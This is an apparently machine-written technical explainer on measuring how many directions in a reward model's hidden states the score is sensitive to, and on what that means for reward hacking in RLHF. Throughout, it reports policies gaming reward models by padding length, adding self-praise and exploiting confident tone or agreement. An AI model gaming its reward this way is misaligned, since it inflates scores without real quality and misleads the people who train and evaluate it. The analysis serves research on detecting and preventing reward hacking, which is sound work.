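# How many directions a reward model is sensitive to, and what that means for exploitation

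## What does it mean for a reward model to be sensitive to a direction?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which should reflect how good the response is. Developers train it to imitate human judgements of which of two answers is better, because most people can make that choice but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The reward model can then score millions of responses that no person will read. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

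A reward model's score is an estimate of quality, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce responses whose scores are too high. How easily that happens should depend partly on which changes to a response affect the score, how many of those changes are independent, and how steeply the score rises along each.

### From pairs of responses to a single score

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a human or AI annotator marks one response in each pair as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking for current information. The annotator preferred the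 second answer, which is correct but also longer and more cautious. We can't tell from this pair alone which of these properties led to the preference.

Training adjusts the network so that the preferred response of each pair, y⁺, scores higher than the rejected one, y⁻. The usual objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, after a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

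Here x is the prompt and r is the score, and training minimises the average of L over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when both responses have the same score, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, so the data can identify only differences between scores.

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Such a model converts a text into a hidden state, a long vector of activations at the last token, and a final layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. Developers remove the final layer and put a reward head in its place, a single weight vector w that gives

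r = wᵀh + b,

with h the last hidden state and b a constant. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model h has 4,096 entries, and for the 70-billion version 8,192. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the insides of reward models, treats w as the natural axis for every question about what the score depends on. There are exceptions to this design. The reward model ArmoRM has 19 outputs for 19 objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. Generative reward models, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) cover in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write a critique in words, and in the purely textual ones the score comes out of that text, with no reward head at all.

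Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N, they sample N responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, they change the weights to raise the average score, usually with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. A larger N, or longer training with a weaker penalty, optimizes the score more strongly.

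### When the score rises and quality does not

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score while the true reward, the quality the score should measure, stagnates or falls. Length is a common example. Annotators choose longer responses somewhat more often, partly for good reasons, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to pad its responses. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), longer responses reliably earn higher scores whether or not they are more helpful or accurate.

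*Writing-Zero* (2025) compares two policies trained for creative writing, one against a scalar reward model and the other against a generative one. The policy trained against the scalar model wrote responses that were 45% longer on average, and it attached about seven times as much explanation of its own merits (a mean length of 417 against 58). The longer responses could still be better writing, but the added self-praise is harder to defend.

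Reward models can also be sensitive to confident tone. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the hedge came before the correct answer, accuracy at picking that answer fell by 22.6% on average. Scores were also sensitive to length, but the sign differed between models. An older model scored verbose answers too high, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored them too low, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one.

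### Slopes and curvatures in a two-variable reward

A reward model represents each response as a hidden state, a point in a space with 4,096 coordinates. Length can be treated as a *direction* in this space. Fein and colleagues computed this direction by taking the average hidden state of verbose correct answers and subtracting the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. Making a response wordier moves its hidden state roughly along this direction. If p is the unit vector in this direction, a step of size ε along it changes the score by ε·wᵀp. The score is sensitive to the direction when wᵀp is large, and unaffected by it when wᵀp is zero.

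Two coordinates are enough to show the rest. Let a stand for the accuracy of a response and b for its length in tens of words, and let the score be

r = 3a + 0.1b.

The gradient is the list of slopes, here (3, 0.1), so one unit of accuracy adds 3 points and one unit of length adds 0.1. The score rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, where the slope is just above 3. The score does not change in the perpendicular direction, (−0.1, 3), so a response can grow by 30 words and lose a tenth of a unit of accuracy without affecting r.

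Length can affect the reward substantially even though the coefficient on b is small. The verbose answers in the study by Fein and colleagues were about 300 words longer than the concise ones, a difference worth 3 points in the toy reward, as much as a whole unit of accuracy. The coefficient also depends on the unit. If b counted thousands of words instead of tens, its coefficient would be 10 and length would be the steeper direction, but no response's score would change. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) makes the general point that changing the coordinates of a network's weights or inputs can alter the geometry almost at will without changing the function. A statement about sensitivity therefore needs a unit, and a natural one is how much real responses vary along the direction.

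The Jacobian extends the gradient to functions with several outputs, with one row of slopes for each output. At ArmoRM's output layer it is a table of 19 rows and 4,096 columns. For a single score it has one row, so at any one response the score has exactly one direction of steepest ascent and, to first order, does not change along any direction perpendicular to it. At the last hidden state this direction is w for every response, so a count of sensitive directions there is always one. The layers before the head are nonlinear, so at earlier layers the gradient differs from one response to the next. Suppose it is (3, 0.1) on mathematics prompts and (0.1, 3) in casual chat. The score is then sensitive to two directions across the whole set of responses, although each response still has only one direction of steepest ascent.

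A standard way to express this is to multiply each gradient by its transpose and average the resulting square matrices over many responses. The eigenvectors of the average are directions at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. For the plain toy reward, the eigenvalues are 9.01 and 0, so there is one sensitive direction. For an equal mix of mathematics and chat, they are about 4.8 and 4.2, so there are two. Real spectra fall off gradually, and the definitions of effective dimension are alternative ways to summarize a spectrum as one number.

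Slope is not curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records how the slopes themselves change, and for r = 3a + 0.1b it is zero everywhere: the function has no curvature and is still steep. Curvature takes over at a peak, where the slopes vanish. Let the score be

r = 3a + 0.1b − a²/2 − b²/200,

which has its maximum at a = 3, b = 10. The Hessian with respect to a and b has eigenvalues −1 and −0.01. One step away from the peak along a costs half a point, and one step along b costs 0.005. The peak is sharp in a and flat in b.

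Confusing slope with curvature can invalidate a robustness guarantee. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived guarantees for image classifiers from the curvature of the loss. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, objects that the derivation drops the slope. Training brings the average slope over the data to zero, but the slopes on individual examples can cancel out without being zero themselves. In a counterexample with three training points, the loss rose more than 210 times as far as the curvature formula allowed. When Opazo perturbed the features of trained image networks by a thousandth of their length, the missing slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term. These results are for classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward model's score.

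### Three functions that can be flat or sharp

Papers on reward hacking speak of flat and sharp "landscapes" without always naming the function. At least three are in use.

| Function | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Score r | the response, or its hidden state | the reward model's weights |
| Training loss L | the reward model's weights | the preference pairs |
| Expected score J | the policy's weights | the reward model |

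A reward model's training loss can be flat in a weight even when its score rises steeply with the feature that weight multiplies. Write the toy reward as r = w₁a + w₂b, where b measures length, and suppose that both responses in every training pair have the same length. The b terms then cancel in the score difference, so the loss does not depend on w₂ and its second derivative in w₂ is zero. But w₂ could still be 0.1 or 50, and at 50 the score rises sharply with every ten extra words.

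Curvature in the weights can also change when the score does not. If we write w₁ = 3 as a product of two weights u·v, then u = 1, v = 3 and u = 0.01, v = 300 give identical scores for every response. But at a minimum of the loss, the curvature with respect to u is proportional to v², so it is 10,000 times larger in the second case. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) showed the same effect in a trained image classifier by rescaling its weights up and down. This changed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its loss in the weights from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, but did not change its robustness to adversarial inputs (small changes chosen to cause errors). A loss that is flat in the weights can also be sensitive to the input. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes an image network at a wide, flat minimum whose loss still jumps under tiny input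 noise.

The curvature of the expected score J in the policy's weights also depends on how those weights change the response. Suppose a single policy weight φ sets the accuracy of the response, a = kφ. The peaked toy reward has curvature −1 in a, so the expected score has curvature −k² in φ. That is −0.0001 for k = 0.01 and −100 for k = 10, even though the reward model and its peak are the same. J also averages over the policy's possible responses, so a narrow spike that the policy rarely hits barely affects it.

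In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue from flatness in the policy's weights to flatness of the score around its responses, and from there to the reward model's accuracy. Their argument assumes that responses vary continuously with Gaussian noise, that the score is smooth, and that the true reward cannot change faster than some fixed rate. They acknowledge that text is discrete, and their argument does not rule out regions where the score is flat but wrong. Walter and colleagues found such regions in classifiers, where adversarial examples often lie in large flat areas in which the network is confidently mistaken.

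### Too few directions or too many

A reward model with few sensitive directions can be exploited because its score leaves out most of what makes a response good. Suppose true quality is 3a + 5c, where a is accuracy and c is care with sources, and the score is 3a. A policy that splits ten units of effort evenly gets a score of 15 and a quality of 40. If training moves all the effort into a, the score doubles to 30 and quality drops to 30. This can happen even if the model scores accuracy perfectly, because the score omits c. Nadaf's library includes a "distortion index" based on the same reasoning, which comes from a theoretical framework by Wang and Huang. The index flags dimensions of quality that an evaluation doesn't cover, on the expectation that optimisation will make them worse.

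The opposite worry is that a reward model is sensitive to too many features like padding, which move the score but have little to do with quality. With one such feature of slope 0.1, a step of length one gains 0.1 points. With ten of them, a step of the same length spread evenly across all ten gains 0.32, and blocking any single feature leaves nine to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that deployed reward models rely on several spurious features that correlate with one another, so fixing one bias redirects the optimisation towards another. These features also carry some real information about quality, so removing them can reduce accuracy. The paper cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of separating length from reward weakened the link between them, but overall accuracy fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators wanted the longer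 answer.

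## How can the sensitive directions be counted?

Sensitive directions are hard to count because the Jacobian of a single score has rank at most one. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that this holds by construction in *RiDEx*, a method for training image generators against reward models. A count above one must therefore come either from gradients that differ between responses, as in the toy example with mathematics and chat prompts, or from curvature, because the Hessian of the score with respect to the input can have many non-zero eigenvalues even at one response.

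### Averaging gradients over many responses

The matrix that gave two sensitive directions in that example is the averaged gradient outer product,

C = E[ ∇r ∇rᵀ ],

where ∇r is the gradient at one response and E is the average over responses. Engineers use the same matrix to find out which combinations of a simulation's inputs matter. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, call the space spanned by its leading eigenvectors the active subspace. Since the eigenvalues are mean squared slopes, an eigenvalue of zero means that the function is constant in that direction. A function varies only within an r-dimensional subspace exactly when all its gradients lie there, as *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets out.

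To estimate C, one samples N responses, runs one backward pass for each to get its gradient, puts the gradients side by side in a matrix, divides the matrix by √N and takes its singular value decomposition. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the estimated C. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, C has about 17 million entries, which is small by the standards of these models.

N gradients span at most N directions, so the count cannot exceed the number of gradients sampled. Constantine and Gleich suggest N = αk·log(m), where m is the number of coordinates, k is the number of eigenvalues of interest and α is a multiplier between 2 and 10. For ten eigenvalues and 4,096 coordinates, that is roughly 170 to 830 responses. Estimating small eigenvalues can take many more responses, because the sample size in Constantine and Gleich's guarantee grows with the square of λ₁/λₖ, the ratio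 of the largest eigenvalue to the one being estimated.

They also recommend looking for a gap in the spectrum, because the error in an estimated subspace is inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. If the fifth and sixth eigenvalues are nearly equal, "the five leading directions" will differ from sample to sample. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) lists energy thresholds and error-based criteria as other ways to choose the cut-off. Repeating the measurement on fresh data is a simple safeguard. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) averages Jacobian products over 8,000 particle events at a layer with 256 activations, and keeps a direction only if it reappears in an independent part of the data.

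Some theoretical work assumes in advance that the count is one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a true reward that depends on its input only through one hidden direction, r*(x) = σ*(θ*ᵀx), so one gradient is enough to find the whole active subspace. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it isn't evidence that human preferences depend on only one direction. The paper's theorem also establishes alignment with θ* for only a constant fraction of the reward model's neurons, so the learned score could still vary along other directions.

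The Hessian can give a different count from C because it misses every direction along which the score rises at a constant rate. A linear score, for example, has no curvature, so its Hessian is zero even though its gradient is not. This omission is serious if the concern is a policy that keeps adding more of one feature. The two matrices do pick out the same directions for the quadratic score r = ½xᵀAx, whose gradient is Ax and whose Hessian is A. With standard normal inputs, C equals A² for this score, as Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018) show in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*.

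### The count depends on the layer

At the last hidden state, the gradient is always w, so C has only one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖w‖². A linear reward head gives one sensitive direction at this layer whether its weights are random or trained, so the count here gives no information about what the model has learned.

The count can change if the gradients are measured one operation earlier. Many language models rescale the hidden state to a roughly fixed length just before the head. Suppose the hidden state has two activations, the head's weights are w = (1, 0), and the rescaling sets the length to one. Before the rescaling, the score depends only on the vector's angle θ, with r = cos θ, so the gradient turns as θ changes. If the vectors at this point have length one and every angle is equally common, C has eigenvalues 0.375 and 0.125. The reward model therefore has two sensitive directions here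 instead of one, although its scores are the same.

ArmoRM mixes 19 outputs in proportions that depend on the prompt. Its gradients with respect to the response's last hidden state all lie in the span of 19 weight vectors, so the number of sensitive directions in that state can be more than one but not more than 19.

A single direction can also combine many features. In r = 3a + 0.1b, accuracy and length share one direction, and w can combine confident tone, formatting and flattery in the same way. So a reward model whose head is sensitive to only one direction can still have any number of exploitable biases.

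Earlier layers are more informative. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) extends the matrix to derivatives at intermediate layers. One of the methods in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses the matrix's top eigenvector as the direction of a concept in a language model's activations. Reward models add a complication, because a 500-token response has 500 hidden states at each layer, or about two million coordinates, and the fortieth token of one response has no particular relation to the fortieth token of another. Researchers have to pool the positions, for instance by treating each token's gradient as a separate sample, and the count will depend on how they do it.

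A narrow layer in a reward model gives an upper limit on the number of sensitive directions at any one input, without any measurement. *ReDiF* (2025) considers image rewards computed from d features, which an encoder extracts from D input values. At any image, at least D − d independent directions leave the features, and therefore the reward, unchanged to first order. These directions can differ from image to image, so the number of sensitive directions across a whole dataset can exceed d.

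### From a spectrum to a single number

Write λᵢ for the eigenvalues and pᵢ for each one's share of their sum. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The entropy-based effective rank is

ER = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ).

A threshold count is the number of eigenvalues above some cut-off, often a percentage of the largest. All three counts equal k when k eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. When the eigenvalues are uneven, the counts can differ widely.

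In a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 9 and ten of 0.1, the eigenvalues sum to 10 and their squares to 81.1, so the participation ratio is 100/81.1, or about 1.2. The largest eigenvalue is 0.9 of the total and each of the others is 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.555 and an effective rank of about 1.7. All 11 directions count at a threshold of 1% of the largest eigenvalue, but only one does at 2%.

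The right number depends on what one wants to know. The ten weak directions account for a tenth of the total mean squared slope. If a developer blocked the dominant direction completely, the root-mean-square length of the gradient would fall from 3.2 to 1, so a policy could still raise the score at about a third of the original rate. A participation ratio of 1.2 makes this remaining sensitivity easy to overlook, while a count of 11 makes the weak directions look as important as the dominant one.

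Papers also differ in whether they put eigenvalues of C or singular values, which are their square roots, into the formulas. The same spectrum then gives quite different answers:

| Measure | From eigenvalues | From singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Number above 1% of the largest | 11 | 11 |

For a Hessian, the participation ratio has to be computed from the absolute values or squares of the eigenvalues, because some eigenvalues can be negative. With eigenvalues of 1 and −1, for example, the formula gives zero if the signs are kept.

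The participation ratio of C equals (E‖g‖²)² / E[(gᵀg′)²], where g and g′ are the gradients at two independently chosen responses. It is 1 when all gradients are identical, and it grows as pairs of gradients get closer to perpendicular. With this formula, one can estimate the ratio by comparing pairs of gradients, without computing eigenvalues.

A threshold count means little unless the threshold is reported with it, because on real spectra the count varies greatly with the threshold. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) decomposes the gradient of a language model's training loss with respect to its logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. Fewer than 1,000 components reproduce 70% of this gradient, but reproducing 99.9% takes up to 30,000 components for a batch of 500,000 tokens.

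An effective rank can also depend more on the measurement than on the network. Yan and colleagues measured how two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, react to changes in an image generator's output. The effective rank was between 31.2 and 32 when they measured 32 directions, and between 62.2 and 64 when they measured 64. The effective rank can't exceed the number of directions measured, and these results are close to that limit, so the true value could be much higher.

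### Weighting slopes by how much responses vary

A steep slope has little effect on actual scores if responses hardly vary along it. Zahm and colleagues therefore solve Cv = λΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, instead of the ordinary eigenvalue problem. When responses vary independently along the sensitive directions, this multiplies each mean squared slope by the variance along its direction.

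Suppose that in the spectrum above the responses have a standard deviation of 0.01 along the steep direction and 1 along each of the other ten. The weighted eigenvalues are then 0.0009 and ten times 0.1, and the participation ratio rises from 1.2 to 10. For a linear score, the weighted eigenvalues add up to the variance of the score. For a smooth non-linear score with Gaussian inputs, the mean squared error of predicting the score from only some of the directions is at most the sum of the omitted eigenvalues. A few directions are therefore enough if the spectrum falls quickly, but they may also be enough if it falls slowly.

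Even the weighted version can rank directions in exactly the wrong order. Zahm and colleagues show this with a sum of sine waves, one per coordinate, in which the waves with small amplitude have high frequency. With standard normal inputs, a wave with amplitude 0.1 and frequency 100 has a mean squared slope about 88 times larger than a wave with amplitude 1 and frequency 1, but contributes about 86 times less to the function's variance. Keeping only the direction with the larger gradient would therefore discard nearly all of the variance.

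Covariance alone may also underestimate how much some directions matter in language models. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) measured the slopes of GPT-2's loss along the differences between pairs of real activation vectors. From the third layer on, these slopes were significantly larger than those along random directions, including random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance.

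The unweighted spectrum is still useful for studying reward hacking, because the covariance describes only the sampled responses, and a policy in training can start to vary along a direction where those responses barely did. The steep direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 would then matter a lot. It seems sensible to compute both spectra and to recompute the weighted one on the policy's later responses.

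### Estimating the spectrum of a large network

Computing C requires only gradients. The Hessian H is harder to compute in full because its number of entries is the square of the number of variables. That is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, and 4 × 10¹² for the two million activations of a 500-token response at one layer. Practical methods use Hessian-vector products, which give Hv for any chosen vector v without storing H. To compute Hv, one takes the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiates the result. This takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

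Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute value. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication by H multiplies the component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 9 and 0.1, two components that start equal are in the ratio 90 to 1 after one step and 8,100 to 1 after two. Removing the direction already found and starting again gives the next eigenvalue. The method converges slowly when the leading eigenvalues are close in size. When they are equal, as the ten small ones are here, it returns an arbitrary mixture of their directions.

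For the whole distribution of eigenvalues, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, use stochastic Lanczos quadrature:

1. Start from a random vector and multiply repeatedly by H, keeping each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. After m steps, express H in the coordinates of these m vectors. The result is a small m × m matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and right beside it.
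3. Compute the eigenvalues of the small matrix, which mark positions in the spectrum of H. The squared first entries of its eigenvectors say how much weight each position gets.
4. Blur each position with a narrow Gaussian, and average the curves from several random starts.

The estimate used 90 steps. On a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, the total area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, where the area under each curve is one. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with more than ten million weights, one random start took about half as long as training the network. The blur has a width of about 0.003, so the method cannot separate smaller eigenvalues from zero. This matters for the Hessian of a training loss, because most of its eigenvalues are close to zero.

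The calculation can be restricted to a few directions of interest. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects the gradients from recent training steps, computes one Hessian-vector product for each dimension of the small space they span, and finds the eigenvalues within that space. This method does not measure curvature outside it.

Random projections require the least computation for networks with many outputs. If v is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and J is the Jacobian, the average of ‖Jv‖² equals the sum of the squared singular values of J. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) uses five such vectors per estimate. This sum doesn't show how the sensitivity is spread across directions. One squared singular value of 9 and ten of 0.1 add up to 10, and so do ten of 1. The method is unnecessary for a model that outputs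 a single score, because one backward pass gives the exact gradient.

### Discrete tokens, finite steps and rescaled weights

Derivatives describe infinitely small changes, but text can only change in discrete steps. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, get around this by differentiating with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. But a small step from one token's embedding usually ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any token, so a count in embedding space can include directions that don't correspond to any possible edit to the text.

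Sensitive directions can also be counted without derivatives. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) builds a table of reward model scores, with a row for each of many text prefixes and a column for each possible next token. It then computes the table's numerical rank. A rank of one would mean that all prefixes share a single pattern of token scores, up to a multiplier. The reward model could represent tables of higher rank than its hidden dimension, but the table it learned had low rank. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) similarly uses reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. Both methods use real text, but neither covers the longer rewrites that a policy can make.

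Slopes can also be poor predictors of how much a score changes over a step of the size that matters. Yan and colleagues compared the slopes of two image-preference scorers, HPSv2 and PickScore, with the actual change in score over a small finite step. The sign agreed in all 32 cases they tested for each scorer, but the median actual change was only about a fifth of what the slope predicted. Across all 496 pairs of cases, ranking by local slope correctly identified the case with the larger change in 136 pairs for HPSv2 and 175 for PickScore, fewer than guessing would. This is a problem for C, which gives the most weight to the inputs with the steepest slopes. However, the gradients in this test passed through the last steps of an image generator as well as the scorer, so the mismatch may not come from the scorer itself.

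The rescaling objection to sharpness in Dinh and colleagues' *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* also applies to counts of sensitive directions. In a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), one can multiply all the weights into a unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without changing any output. This rescaling changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights, so it can also change any count based on them.

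Counts in the activations have the same weakness, but weighting C by the covariance of the activations removes it. Suppose that two hidden units vary independently with variance 1, and that C has an eigenvalue of 1 along each, for a participation ratio of 2. Rescaling the first unit to make its activation ten times larger makes the slope along it ten times smaller. The eigenvalues of C become 0.01 and 1, and the participation ratio drops to 1.02. But the variance of the first unit rises to 100, so the covariance-weighted eigenvalues are still 1 and 1. The weighted spectrum stays the same under any invertible linear change of the activations, which is a strong reason to use it when comparing different reward models.

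### What researchers have measured

No one seems to have published such a spectrum for a reward model that scores text. Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found neither an averaged-gradient spectrum nor a spectrum of the score's Hessian with respect to its input. A few hundred backward passes would give a first estimate of the gradient spectrum at one layer, so the compute required can't explain why it is missing.

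Researchers have used the gradients of learned rewards for purposes other than counting sensitive directions. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) mapped which pixels a reward function was sensitive to. These maps show where the sensitivity lies in each input, but not how many sensitive directions there are overall. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measured how much several image rewards change per unit of distance in an image generator's latent space, and found maximum ratios between 0.0018 and 0.0025. These ratios measure the size of the sensitivity and don't depend on the number of sensitive directions.

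The closest evidence on direction comes from Yan and colleagues' tests on HPSv2 and PickScore, with 256 generation states for each. A small step along HPSv2's own gradient moved its score by about 1.56 points on average, while a random step of equal size moved it by 0.002. A large gap is expected in high dimensions. In D dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/D of the squared slope, so with 4,096 coordinates the typical slope along it is 1/64 of the steepest. A reward model can therefore look flat under random noise and still be steep in some direction. Directions shuffled between states did no better than random ones, which suggests that the sensitive direction changes from image to image. But Yan and colleagues didn't average the gradients into a spectrum, so their tests don't show how many sensitive directions there are.

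Several published spectra look similar but describe a network's internal representation rather than its score. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) applies the participation ratio to the Jacobians of image encoders and finds a flat spectrum for Barlow Twins and steep ones for CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a modified Jacobian that exactly reproduces the model's output at a given input has very low rank. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) studies reward models for edited images and reports an effective rank of 91.77 for its own model against 46.86 for a baseline. Effective rank here measures how widely the hidden states are spread, and the score could be sensitive to all of those directions or only one.

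Yan and colleagues tested whether the representation's sensitivity to a direction can be used as a proxy for the score's sensitivity to it. They split the reward gradient into a part along the directions that most changed the CLIP or DINOv2 representation and a part at right angles to them, then took steps of equal size along each. Steps along the first part changed the representation strongly but produced less than 40% of the reward gain from the full gradient, while steps along the second part produced more than 95%.

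## How many directions inside a reward model carry its judgements and its known biases?

The score depends on a single direction in the last hidden state, the reward head w, but w can combine any number of features. Researchers have therefore searched the hidden states for directions along which preferred and rejected responses differ, and for directions that carry a particular bias. Some of these studies measure what the hidden state contains without checking how much of it the head uses.

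### Principal components of preference differences

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from two existing reward models, Gemma-2B-RM, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, and Llama3-8B-RM, whose hidden states have 4,096. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, they subtract the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much these differences, z, vary along them. Any of these directions can serve as a reward head, and they call the collection of heads Decomposed Reward Models.

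The first component alone did about as well as a head trained on the same pairs. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses, the component was right on 73.5% of pairs for the smaller model and 86.9% for the larger, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for the trained heads. On RPR, which tests preferences for specific qualities such as humour or scientific rigour, the component did slightly better than the trained head for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger.

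Luo and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this: for small scores, they argue, the head that best fits the preferences is approximately a principal component. Expanding the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't support them:

−log σ(wᵀz) ≈ 0.693 − wᵀz/2 + (wᵀz)²/8.

PCA subtracts the mean from the differences, so the middle term averages to zero. To this order, the mean held all the information about which response people preferred. The last term grows with the variance along w, so among heads of equal length, the loss is lowest on the component with the least variance.

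A more likely explanation is that both networks were already reward models. Their earlier training separated good and bad responses along the direction of each model's reward head, so the hidden states probably vary a lot in that direction and PCA recovers it. A plain language model would be a better test. The paper includes one, Gemma-2-9B-it, but reports only weighted combinations of its components, so we don't know how well its first component does alone.

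Later components seem to specialise. In Gemma-2B-RM, component 9 (counting from zero) picked the preferred response on 96.4% of the humour pairs, compared with 69.0% for the trained head, and on 79.8% of the user-friendliness pairs, where the trained head was at chance. Component 12 was best for storytelling and linguistic creativity. These figures are inflated because they are the best results out of many heads, on categories that may have only 80 or so examples, but luck is unlikely to explain gaps this large. They show that the hidden state contains information about humour and user-friendliness, and suggest that the trained head makes little use of it.

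To adapt to a particular quality, Luo and colleagues weight the heads by how well each one fits a few labelled examples, 5 per quality on RPR and 15 on RewardBench. With 100 heads, this raised Gemma-2B-RM's score on RPR from 71.4% to 90.0%. The 100 heads are 50 components and their negatives, because PCA doesn't determine which end of a component people prefer. Adding more heads brought no further gain, but this doesn't establish that only about 50 directions out of 2,048 carry human preferences.

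Two results count against that reading. Random directions weighted by the same procedure reached 84.8%, so about 70% of the improvement over the trained head didn't depend on principal components. For Llama3-8B-RM, however, random directions did worse, and one of the two kinds fell below the trained head. With only three labelled examples, fewer heads sometimes worked better than more, because three examples can't determine many weights. The plateau may therefore reflect the size of the labelled sample as much as the number of useful directions. However many heads are used, their weighted sum is still a single reward head.

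### Sparse features and concept directions

Another way to count directions is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Many dictionary entries correspond to a recognisable topic or property, and researchers call these entries features.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a reward model out of such features. They recorded how often each feature was active on preferred and on rejected responses, and kept the 128 features most strongly associated with each. They projected the hidden state onto these 256 directions and used a small network with one hidden layer to turn the projections into a score. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task and Gemma-2-9B-it as the underlying model, SparseRM was the most accurate of the reward models they compared on truthfulness, and it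 beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

Like ArmoRM's 19 outputs, the 256 projections set an upper limit on the number of sensitive directions at that layer. But 256 was a design choice, and Liu, Li and colleagues selected a separate set of features for each task. The number of directions needed might be far smaller for truthfulness alone and much larger for a general reward model.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead put a linear head on the whole dictionary, halfway up a Llama-3 model. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, and the number of active features is 3/64 of the hidden size. The 8-billion-parameter version therefore has 65,536 features, with 192 active on any one response. One feature responds to calculations and programming and has a small positive weight in the head.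 Another responds to ethical considerations.

The head is linear in the features, so the score is sensitive to only one direction in feature space. In the hidden state before the autoencoder, the gradient combines only the features active on a given response, so it changes with the active set, and there could be many sensitive directions across responses. The 192 active features limit how many properties contribute to a single score, but not how many a policy could find during training.

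*SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. A general count, not limited to safety, would require the dot product of w with every feature in the dictionary. Nadaf proposes using these dot products to check whether a few features have much larger values than the rest, and whether those few explain most of the variation in the score, but reports no results.

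Nadaf measured six concept directions in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, each from contrasting pairs of texts. Their cosines with w were 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity, 0.29 for helpfulness and for formality, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016, so all six are far larger than chance would produce. If the six directions were perpendicular to one another, they would account for about half of the squared length of w.

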